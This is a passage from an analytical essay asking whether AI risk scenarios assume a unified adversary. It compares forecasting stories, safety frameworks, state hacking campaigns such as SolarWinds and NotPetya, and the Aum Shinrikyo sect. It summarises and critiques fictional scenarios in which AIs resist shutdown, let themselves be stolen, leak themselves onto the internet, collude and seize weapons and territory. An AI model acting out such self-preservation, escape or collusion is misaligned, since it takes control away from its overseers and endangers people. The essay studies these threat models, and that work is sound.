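The AI Futures Project's own follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption that the AIs have one goal. It starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it puts OpenBrain only a month ahead of two American rivals. The AIs that matter most by the end have different goals. Elara-3 is mostly loyal to its developers, while Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-1 have each developed aims of their own.

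Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1 mistrusts both Agent-4 and its own developers, but the two AIs agree to something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both models working throughout the Chinese company. Later, after both governments have moved to shut Agent-4 down, it leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. It and Deep-2, Deep-1's improved successor, gain control of weapons in many countries.

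By December 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they settle. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The AIs jointly design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. None of them has a flawless plan, and Elara-3, the loyal AI, accepts the deal because it would rather take a smaller share than risk a war. Deep-2 and Agent-4 never share a goal, but humanity still loses three-quarters of space to them.

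The story is less careful about the unity of Agent-4 itself. Agent-4 can resist attempts to change its goals, which explains why its copies would keep the same goals in different hands. But by late November those copies are running in more than a dozen countries and among hackers and terrorists, without the shared memory they had at OpenBrain. The narration still treats "Agent-4" as one actor that observes, decides and negotiates, and doesn't explain how a copy in Brazil learns what a copy in Pakistan has promised.

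Kokotajlo concedes that the adversary in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* gives up too easily, the opposite of the flaw critics might have expected. In that ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down, and Kokotajlo now thinks it would probably find some way to resist.

### Human attackers and mixed coalitions

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. In 2025 versions, OpenAI considers first whether a model could help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and then whether it could help an expert create a new kind of threat. Anthropic considers first individuals or groups with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and then state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Most of the attackers in the policies Zhang collected are vaguer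 versions of these types.

Security standards also rank attackers by capability. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain's security using levels from the research institute RAND. The second level protects against low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups, the third against insiders and top criminal syndicates, and the fourth and fifth against nation states.

These ladders don't address whether attackers agree with one another or stick to a plan, so they do assume unity. Anthropic's wording covers individuals and groups in the same phrase, which means one science graduate and six who quarrel count as the same attacker. This may not matter much, because the frameworks are mostly meant to measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and whether a model can explain a difficult step in making a weapon doesn't depend on how well the attackers get along. The omission matters more when a developer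 estimates how likely a whole attack is to succeed, as with the hospital gang's six steps.

The human attackers in *AI 2027* vary in competence and are sometimes divided. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in a tightly timed operation, taking about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers. The active phase lasts under two hours, and a monitoring program detects the theft too late. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it waited too long and infiltrated the wrong places. Retaliatory American cyberattacks do little damage. Hawks and doves in the Chinese leadership disagree about whether to threaten Taiwan or attempt another theft.

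Richard Ngo proposes to stop separating human attackers from disloyal AIs. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research at OpenAI, Ngo argues that once AIs act as agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to do something harmful on its own, and that what follows will look much like what happens when an AI decides to do the same thing unprompted.

The defences overlap too. Developers need much of the same equipment to monitor what an AI does as to monitor what its users do. Checking whether a model will turn on its developers under certain conditions resembles checking whether somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. And a secret message by which one AI leads another to misbehave resembles a jailbreak, a prompt written by a human to get round a model's safeguards.

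Ngo would replace the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. Either the AIs or the humans may be in charge, and it may be unclear which. Ngo thinks the actor's size usually matters more than who is in charge. For example, someone worried about terrorists making biological weapons may want to restrict access to AI models. Someone worried about states making these weapons may want the models to be open, because states will have the models anyway and openness helps the defenders.

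This definition assumes less than the frameworks do, because it leaves the coalition's internal structure open. But it requires a shared aim of seizing power, so it is a poor fit for disasters that nobody intends. Defenders trying to break up a coalition would also need some of the information that Ngo says they can usually do without. They could arrest or bribe a human leader, but if the leader is an AI, arresting its human helpers may change very little.

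### Disasters that need no plan

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejects the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and describes two other kinds of failure. The first involves no adversary. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which increasingly differs from what they want. For example, a city might use AI to reduce reported crime, which is easier than reducing actual crime.

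In the second kind of failure, AIs seek influence but don't share a single plan. According to the summary in a review by DeepMind's researchers, an AI that seeks influence will do well in training because, while it has little influence, the best way to gain more is to do what its overseers want. Such AIs spread through the economy. People may notice some serious failures, such as an AI-run company stealing the money it manages, but they depend on the technology too much to give it up. Then, in a period of stress, one AI does something catastrophic, which changes conditions for the others and sets off a cascade.

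Consistency over time matters in Christiano's scenario because training favours AIs that keep seeking influence. The AIs don't need to share a goal or communicate, but the cascade does require many separate failures to happen close together and to harm people instead of cancelling out. AIs in different jobs might check one another, as newspapers and regulators check companies today. The reviewers complain that Christiano isn't specific about which systems fail or how, and ask why people wouldn't keep AI out of military decisions. A sceptic could say that Christiano doesn't assume a conspiracy as the cause but still assumes effects much like those of one.

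*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a scenario that doesn't require even influence-seeking AIs and could happen if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. States have had to consider their people's interests to some extent because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have had to because they needed workers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, these institutions lose a reason to serve people, and each one that changes puts pressure on the rest.

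*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among many AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, AIs have compatible goals but fail to act together. For example, two self-driving cars that follow different national conventions might both try to let an ambulance through, but block it because one pulls to the right and the other to the left. In conflict, AIs want different things and harm bystanders as they compete. A lack of coordination would make both of these failures worse. In collusion, the AIs' cooperation is the problem, as it is in scenarios with a unified adversary.

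Even some arguments about power-seeking AI don't depend on a single adversary. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the case into six claims that must all be true, and puts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Two of the claims are that AIs seeking power will collectively cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and that this behaviour will grow "in aggregate" until humanity permanently loses control. Both could be true even if the AIs never cooperated.

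### The scenarios compared

In the table, "argued" means the writer gives reasons for the property, "premise" means the story explicitly assumes it, and "taken for granted" means the text relies on it without comment.

| Scenario | Adversary | Goal unity | Coordination | Consistency over time | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One dominant AI | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
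| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sable, one AI on 200,000 processors | Premise | Premise | Argued | Argued |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 | 300,000 copies of one model | Argued for the collective | Argued | Argued in part | Flawed |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-5 | 400,000 copies of one model | Argued | Argued briefly | Argued | Argued |
| AI Futures Project | Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Absent between the two; argued within Agent-4 | Argued between the two; taken for granted within Agent-4 | Argued | Flawed |
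| Developers' frameworks | Novices, experts, states | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Graded by skill and resources |
| Ngo | Coalition of humans and AIs | Part of the definition | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Christiano, first failure | None | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Christiano, second failure | Many influence-seeking AIs | Not needed | Not needed | Argued | Not needed |
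| *Gradual Disempowerment* | None | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Hammond and colleagues, miscoordination | AIs with compatible goals | Part of the definition | Absent | Not needed | Not needed |
| Hammond and colleagues, conflict | AIs with different goals | Absent | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

### What does a story commit its writer to?

Vivid stories make it easy to overlook an assumption. The analysts Heuer described preferred the explanation whose parts fitted together best, and readers of fiction do the same. Sable's 200,000 processors all work towards one end, and readers may find the danger convincing partly because the plot gives Sable no chance to undermine its own efforts.

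Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the broader complaint that the book offers parables and a long piece of fiction instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no predictions that anyone could test on existing AIs. They don't single out Sable's unity, but they quote a passage that depends on unity. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training AIs to raising dragons, and say that how slowly the dragons grow makes little difference, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons mature. The nod seems a more important weakness, because the dragons would have to want the same thing, trust one another and act at the same moment.

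Disagreement about whether people can make AI safe by trial and error also stems largely from disagreement about whether AIs would wait for one another before acting. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during this stage if the AIs failed separately and visibly, but not if they held back until they could act together.

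Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction", and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path unlikely. For example, a story with ten choices, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has a probability of about 11%. They add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the real future will be full of odd details that would make a story harder to believe, so theirs is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". The first part of the book makes the argument, and they would have liked to tell a hundred stories to show that nearly all of them end badly.

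This is a fair defence of the parallel scaling law, and of anything else that differs from one story to the next. Many unlikely paths can add up to a likely ending. But it doesn't protect a step that all the paths share. If every path to extinction requires AIs to coordinate against humans, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) \le P(\text{coordination}),$$

however many stories there are. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways in which such a story could begin. In the most gradual one, progress never jumps and people patch each problem as it comes, until one Tuesday the world reaches the point at which "coordinated AIs would succeed at cutting humanity out of the loop". The single mind has gone, but the coordination is still there.

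Two other pages on the site argue openly for the coordination. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares this kind of oversight to a city where a few children rule over feuding sociopaths and pay them to inform on one another. The payments work only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes whether one AI will dominate as a "hard call", and suggests how several could come to trust one another, perhaps by inspecting each other's minds or, in the case of two AIs, by jointly building a third to represent them both. Experiments with groups of agents bear on whether this would happen.

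A more troublesome footnote on the same page defines "a single AI" as any amount of machinery that "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows", and counts instances working towards the same end as pieces of one AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do this to keep the explanation simple, which is reasonable. But a single AI then has unified goals by definition, and a million copies that came into conflict would count as several AIs. Readers who have learned that a single AI might take over still don't know whether the copies of a real model would count as a single AI.

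Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as their best guess and give its goal as "predictive accuracy", although they also say they aren't particularly attached to this scenario and have offered prizes for alternatives. A forecaster can't excuse an assumption by saying that every story must pick one path. So if copies of advanced models turn out to compete for resources inside their own company, that will count against *AI 2027* in a way it wouldn't count against the Sable story. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to accept this standard, since they invite readers to judge years later who was right, and the 2026 follow-up changed both the number of rivals and Agent-4's reaction to being shut down.

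The charge that AI risk scenarios simply assume a unified adversary is therefore wrong about Christiano, Kulveit and Hammond, whose scenarios end in disaster without one. It is mostly wrong about Bostrom, who argued for the unity, and about Sable, where the assumption is easy to see and remove. It is partly right about the two AI Futures Project stories, which explain how copies of a model come to cooperate but rely on the name "Agent-4" instead of an explanation once the copies have scattered. The charge is most accurate for the attacker types in developers' frameworks, which contain no argument for unity. Those frameworks are also the only texts discussed here that companies use to decide when a model needs more protection.

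## How unified are hostile states in practice?

AI developers' frameworks rank states among the most capable adversaries because states have the most money, staff and time. Forensic reports, indictments and a large leak have exposed several state hacking operations in detail, so outsiders can sometimes check whether a state also acts as a single, coordinated adversary.

### Two Russian services in one network

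In spring 2016 the US Democratic National Committee hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate a suspected break-in. The company's own account (CrowdStrike, 2020) describes two groups of Russian hackers in the network. One, which the company calls Cozy Bear, had been there since the summer of 2015. The other, Fancy Bear, broke in separately in April 2016. The US government has since identified Cozy Bear with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Fancy Bear with the GRU, its military intelligence service.

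The investigators found no collaboration between the two groups and no sign that either knew about the other. Both broke into the same systems and stole the same passwords, using different tools. This duplication is the most telling sign that they were not coordinating, because every password theft risks setting off an alarm, and a service that could have asked the other for a password would have had little reason to take that risk.

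On 28 April the DNC's IT contractor noticed somebody opening several users' password vaults, which no legitimate user would do, and two days later the DNC called in CrowdStrike. The company's timeline doesn't identify which group was responsible. But Fancy Bear had only just arrived, whereas Cozy Bear had been in the network for months despite repeated FBI warnings to the contractor. If Fancy Bear opened the vaults, one Russian service caused the other to lose its access, because CrowdStrike removed both in June.

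CrowdStrike considered this normal for Russia, where the intelligence services have overlapping duties, rarely share information and occasionally steal each other's sources. It said Western agencies would almost never go after the same target without checking with one another first. CrowdStrike cited a study for its account of the Russian services but gave no source for its claim about Western agencies. The comparison reverses the pattern Jervis described, since an American company judged a foreign state to be more divided than its own side.

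The Russian services didn't coordinate inside the DNC's network, but they could still have been directed from above. The Senate Intelligence Committee found support for the assessment that President Putin had approved and directed aspects of the wider campaign to influence the election. The GRU also persisted after losing access to the DNC's network, copying about 300 gigabytes of data from the DNC's cloud account three months later, in September. Moscow may have kept its services ignorant of each other on purpose, much as Saddam Hussein split up his armed forces. Forensic evidence from the DNC's computers can't rule that out.

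### A contractor with dozens of customers

On 18 February 2024, an anonymous user posted a large collection of internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024), security experts believed the documents were genuine and the company worked closely with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with the military. Dakota Cary, an analyst quoted in the article, said government demand for particular targets drives a competitive market of independent hackers for hire.

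The market was busy but not very lucrative. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They said the company asked between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it dealt with at least 43 bureaus of the police and the Ministry of State Security. Some bureaus requested a target in advance. In other cases, i-Soon stole the data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

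Those buyers found it hard to judge quality. The Stack's *Tools, gripes of contractor working for China's Ministry of Public Security* contrasts the hacking contractor's boasts, in sales presentations, of having breached or targeted NATO, India's defence ministry and Britain's National Crime Agency with its employees' complaints about pay and slow product development. The documents, which the company had failed to protect, also revealed poor security and shady business practices.

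The source of the leak is uncertain. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), John Hultquist of the security firm Mandiant said the leaker could have been a rival intelligence service, a dissatisfied insider or a rival contractor. An analyst who pictures China's hackers as one organisation would be unlikely to consider the last two.

The state did have some control. *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 2*, a report by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV), describes one channel. i-Soon was a third-level partner of a Chinese government database of software flaws, and had to supply at least five new, non-critical flaws each year to keep that status. But this is the kind of control a large customer has over a supplier. The state could secure a flow of useful material without anyone in Beijing choosing each victim.

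Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* links the company I-SOON to three hacking groups that analysts had tracked under separate names: RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. A shared supplier could explain why the groups' tools and targets overlap, but it doesn't mean that they share a plan.

An opponent organised like this is in some ways harder for a defender to predict than a disciplined one. A company may conclude that it is safe because it sees no reason for China's leaders to want its data, but an i-Soon salesman only had to guess that one of several dozen bureaus might pay for the data.

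### An attack that nobody could steer

On 27 June 2017, a program later named NotPetya began destroying data on Ukrainian computers. It arrived through M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. The attackers had been adding a backdoor to its updates since at least April. NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but paying couldn't bring the files back. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

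Up to its release, the operation looks like the work of a competent planner. After that, NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions, using flaws in Windows and passwords it collected along the way. It could spread out of Ukraine through any foreign company with an office there. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, put the total above $10 billion. NotPetya even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

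Some security researchers suspected that the GRU wanted the wider damage, as a warning to foreigners doing business in Ukraine. The infection at Rosneft counts against this, though not decisively. Even if Moscow was pleased with the result, it couldn't have picked the victims one by one or called the program back.

In the hospital plan, each failed step lowered the attacker's chance of success. By that standard, NotPetya's makers executed their plan imperfectly, but the failure made the attack more harmful. Multiplying an attacker's chances of completing each step estimates how likely the attacker is to get what it wants, and leaves out damage that the attacker didn't want or didn't care about.

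An attacker's mistakes can limit the harm. In May 2017, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that the US government attributes to North Korea, locked computers in about 150 countries. Its makers had programmed it to check a web address that nobody owned and to shut down if the address responded. A British researcher registered the address, which stopped most of the spread.

### Patience at SolarWinds

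The best-known coordinated campaign of recent years, like NotPetya, reached its victims through a software update. Hackers whom the US government identified in 2021 as the SVR, the service behind Cozy Bear, broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. In autumn 2019 they added harmless code to Orion to test whether they could do it unnoticed. They waited until the following spring to insert a backdoor, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers in an ordinary update.

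About 18,000 customers installed the backdoored update to SolarWinds' Orion software. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks on each machine, checked for security tools and disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic. The hackers then chose whom to pursue. According to the White House, they compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, fewer than 1% of the organisations that had installed the update. In June 2020 they removed their tools from SolarWinds' systems. Nobody discovered the campaign until December, when the security company FireEye, itself a victim, investigated a second phone registered on an employee's account.

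Several features of the operation made this degree of coordination easier. One service ran it, so nobody had to share secrets with the GRU. The hackers were spying, so they could be patient and didn't have to break into every target at once. SolarWinds itself delivered the backdoor, so the hackers could concentrate on a few valuable victims. Each further step needed a human decision, so they kept the control that the GRU gave up when it released NotPetya.

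Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's analysts thought more than a thousand engineers had probably worked on the SolarWinds attack. If so, the SVR managed a very large team without a leak. But the analysts were inferring the team's size from its results, which is how Jervis thought observers overrate an opponent. Microsoft also found a second piece of malware in SolarWinds' Orion software that was probably the work of a different attacker. The two attackers weren't necessarily working together just because they had compromised the same product, and the same was true of the two intruders in the DNC's network.

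| Operation | Goal unity | Coordination | Consistency over time | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC, 2015–16 | Partial: both services wanted the party's secrets, possibly for different uses | No sign of any between the services | High within each service | Skilled, but both lost their access in June 2016 |
| i-Soon | Partial: officials wanted intelligence and the company wanted sales | Loose, through a market | Dependent on what buyers wanted | Uneven |
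| NotPetya, 2017 | Apparently high | Good before release, none afterwards | High: the GRU attacked Ukraine repeatedly | Destructive, but out of control |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | High | High | High | Very good until the discovery |

These operations can't show how often states are well coordinated, because the public mostly learns about the ones that somebody detected and may never hear of the quietest. In February 2024, the month of the i-Soon leak, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. So one government can employ both a quarrelsome contractor and hackers who stay hidden for years, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

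### Deterrence between two planners

To deter a rival, a government must make threats that the rival understands, carry them out if necessary and stop when the rival gives way. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

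Suppose an American project is about to hand AI research over entirely to AIs, which would then design their own successors. Chinese spies notice, and China's leaders conclude that an American monopoly on superintelligence would threaten their survival. They order sabotage, beginning with covert cyberattacks and moving up to strikes on data centres if those fail. American leaders can foresee all this, so they hold the project back. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on sabotage before the danger arrives, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation afterwards.

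The deterrence argument treats each country as a single actor. "China" has to observe, interpret and decide, while "the United States" has to foresee the response and restrain companies it doesn't own. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney acknowledges this simplification and calls it somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role if sabotage begins.

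Delaney puts the chance that China would expect near-total loss of power at about 70%. Given that, there is a 60% chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and given both, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying them,

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

Internal division has already lowered some of these numbers. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, that institutions may find it hard to start a sabotage campaign, and that hawks in Washington could prevent a settlement.

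Most of the critics' objections would apply even to two perfectly unified states. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which is obviously the one to attack. A rival may not see the progress or be able to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises similar doubts about red lines and whether sabotage would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also recalls a warning in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that two states watching each other nervously could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

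Other objections do concern unity. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that an American government might refuse a sensible settlement because negotiating under threat would look weak, or accept a bad one because of anti-war feeling. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, often at several sites, so a foreign spy service would have to watch them all. It is harder for a rival to tell when a country's AI effort has become a threat if that effort is less centralised.

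Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these complaints are really about racing to superintelligence, which would make states fear one another with or without MAIM. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line and argue that vaguer threats can also deter. On whether governments would have the foresight to act, they note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have orders to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, "even in low-stakes situations".

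This last reply makes MAIM less dependent on a single far-sighted decision-maker, because much of the sabotage could come from organisations following their routines, as in Allison's organisational process model. But it also makes restraint harder to explain. If an agency can prepare sabotage without much direction from above, rival states will wonder whether the leadership can make it stop. Some weapons, such as NotPetya, also keep doing damage after their makers stop.

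Signals are also harder to read when it is unclear who authorised them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work without anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. They also say that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognises the attack as a warning. An American laboratory that finds an intruder in its network might be seeing an official warning from Beijing, routine espionage or a contractor gathering material to sell. The American and German governments misread their agents' behaviour in Samoa in much the same way.

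Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Their beliefs about each other's unity presumably matter too. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) reviews psychological research suggesting that when motives are ambiguous, American observers tend to explain behaviour by the actor's fixed character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. If this carries over from judging people to judging states, American officials may be too quick to see a stray intrusion as proof of what China is like. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders and intelligence agencies rely on different signals, so the observing state isn't a single observer either.

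In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative, which is to make the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. This depends less on the opponent being unified, because backup sites and better security work against any saboteur, whether or not a president approved the operation. Mazarr also favours resilience but adds formal promises between governments not to attack each other's AI projects, which are useful only if each government controls its own hackers.

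### Who directs China's AI effort?

Nesta's *Promoting nationally, acting locally* stressed early on how much of China's AI development depended on provincial and city governments, which connected leading companies with research institutes. Many Western readers took the national AI plan that China's State Council published in 2017 as the start of a campaign run from the top, a reading the paper disputed. People who describe China as a unified actor in AI often begin with that plan.

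Recent studies of companies mostly support the objection. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* analyses records from the government's registry of generative AI and concludes that private companies drive development. These companies pursue specialised models rather than a single national approach, and local governments compete to attract them with money. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *China scaling AI like platform company*, compare the state to a company that runs an online marketplace and sets the terms on which others compete. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe a government that invests, regulates and buys, largely without coercion, which is close to how Chinese officials dealt with i-Soon.

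*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a large analysis of Chinese AI policy directives issued between 1980 and 2024, gives the central government a bigger role. It uses a trained classifier to compare pairs of directives and detect when one broadens, narrows or reverses another. It finds such changes in 9.7% of national pairs and 7.6% of ministerial ones, but only 1.6% of provincial ones. Provinces mostly continue or carry out existing policy, though the rate of such changes ranges from 15.5% in Anhui to 0.5% in Jilin.

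These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Beijing may control the wording of policy while companies decide what to build. The classifier also analyses only documents, so a province that copied a national directive word for word and then ignored it would probably appear obedient.

Control over AI in China may be shifting towards the central government. Bartley argues that the older picture of China as a fragmented authoritarian state, in which ministries and provinces bargain over policy, is becoming less accurate as the Communist Party treats AI as a matter of national security and tightens its control. Bartley still describes the system as a hybrid, with tension between central coordination and local autonomy.

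The important question for MAIM is what Beijing could do in an emergency. It might let companies compete over chatbots for years and still be able to take over a single project, hide it or shut it down. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese companies must assist the government whenever it asks. But a legal duty to obey doesn't guarantee compliance, as Iraq's ministers found when they tried to persuade their staff to cooperate with inspectors. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI policy, finds that the sources on China document plans for coordination more fully than cases where someone raised a problem and the government corrected it. Outsiders therefore know much less about how quickly Beijing could make people stop than about what it has told them to do.

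## How unified are criminal and terrorist groups in practice?

A gang can't sue a member who steals from it, and a terrorist group can't advertise for a better chemist. Both have fewer ways than a state to make people follow a plan, so it would be reasonable to expect less unity from them. Some of the best evidence comes from three groups whose inner workings later became public. Leaders of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo gave interviews in prison, and the ransomware gangs Conti and Black Basta lost their internal chats to leakers. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

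### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He later told his followers that he was a saviour and that the world was about to end. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the sect's membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The sect owned some two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leaders included a physicist, a doctor and a chemist with a master's degree. It would have ranked very high among attackers judged only by their skills, money and tools.

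Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of what the sect did with these advantages, in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They interviewed former leaders of the sect, several of whom were then awaiting execution.

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, could start a weapons programme simply by ordering it. In 1990 the sect spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which Asahara himself won only 1,783 votes. He then decided that ordinary people weren't worth saving and ordered senior followers to obtain a biological weapon. They treated even baffling orders as the will of a god, so he could redirect people and money immediately. By 1994 the sect had its own ministries, modelled on those of the Japanese government.

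The same hierarchy put unsuitable people in charge. Seiichi Endo, the minister of health, ran the biological programme, though he had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one the work required. He owed his rank mostly to his religious standing and his fundraising, and that rank kept his programme going through repeated failures. Masami Tsuchiya, the sect's most capable chemist, had almost no power. By his own account, he was severely scolded in April 1994 when he complained that his superiors had chosen a colleague's inferior method. Hideo Murai, the minister of science, ignored a warning that a vehicle for an attack would catch fire, and he was inside when it did.

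According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, much as Saddam Hussein's commanders reported successes while they were losing. This made it harder for Asahara to learn of problems.

Secrecy also hurt the sect's weapons work by cutting it off from outside help. Aum kept most of the work within its inner circle, which Bleek puts at roughly a dozen people. Instead of looking for specialists, as a company would, it picked whichever trusted member seemed closest to what it needed. (An AI model that could replace the missing specialist would weaken this constraint.) The sect also built equipment it could have bought, even though it had all the money it needed in the early 1990s, according to Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor. When attacks failed, nobody could ask an outside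 expert why. Endo blamed the equipment that others had built, while others blamed what he had made.

Even people in the circle didn't trust one another. When Nakagawa once asked about work in Endo's laboratory, Endo became defensive. Each suspected that the other had secret instructions from Asahara, but they kept working together. Bitter Winter, a magazine about religious freedom, reports that as the leaders grew more afraid of spies, they gave members polygraph tests and a supposed truth serum.

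Asahara also used crime to bind people to the group. One former member testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime, and that they watched each other and assumed somebody else would object if anything was wrong. After taking part in the murder of a lawyer and his family in 1989, Nakagawa became anxious and depressed. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa said the experience built up his trust in Asahara. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the leaders hesitated when they moved from killing chosen individuals to planning mass murder.

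Convicted murderers benefit from claiming that they only followed orders, so this picture of obedience may make the sect look more centrally directed than it was. Danzig and colleagues largely believe them anyway, because the interviews took place long after the trials, the interviewees often admitted their own responsibility, and more objective accounts agreed with theirs.

Asahara's central control of Aum didn't produce a steady plan. He demanded attacks at short notice and set production targets that the sect couldn't meet. Tsuchiya kept receiving new research projects while he was still working on sarin, the nerve agent Aum is now best known for. Builders rushed the factory that was supposed to make sarin in bulk. It never produced any, and the sect stopped running it in December 1994 after a series of accidents. The biological programme stopped and restarted, and Bleek attributes its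 revival in 1992 to Asahara's whims, since no outside event seems to explain it.

The sect also overestimated how coordinated its opponents were, which fits the centralised-direction bias. In autumn 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police didn't know that the sect was building a weapons plant on the land, but its leaders took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled their facilities. Asahara later concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism had been a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

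Aum still killed people with sarin. In June 1994 it attacked judges in the city of Matsumoto who were about to rule in a commercial dispute involving the sect. According to Fox News, the wind shifted and the sarin killed eight people in nearby homes, while the judges survived. Police focused on a local resident who had weedkiller at home. The following January, a news report about chemical traces near one of the sect's compounds frightened its leaders into destroying their sarin. In March they learned that police would raid them on the 22nd. On the 18th they planned an attack on the Tokyo subway. They hurriedly made more sarin and carried out the attack on the 20th, killing 13 people. The official count of the injured exceeds 6,000, though Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

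Police pressure helped trigger Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, but it also made the attack less deadly, because the sect had destroyed its sarin supply and had two days to replace it. The sarin used in the subway was about half as potent as the sarin used in Matsumoto.

### Why secret groups leave so much paper

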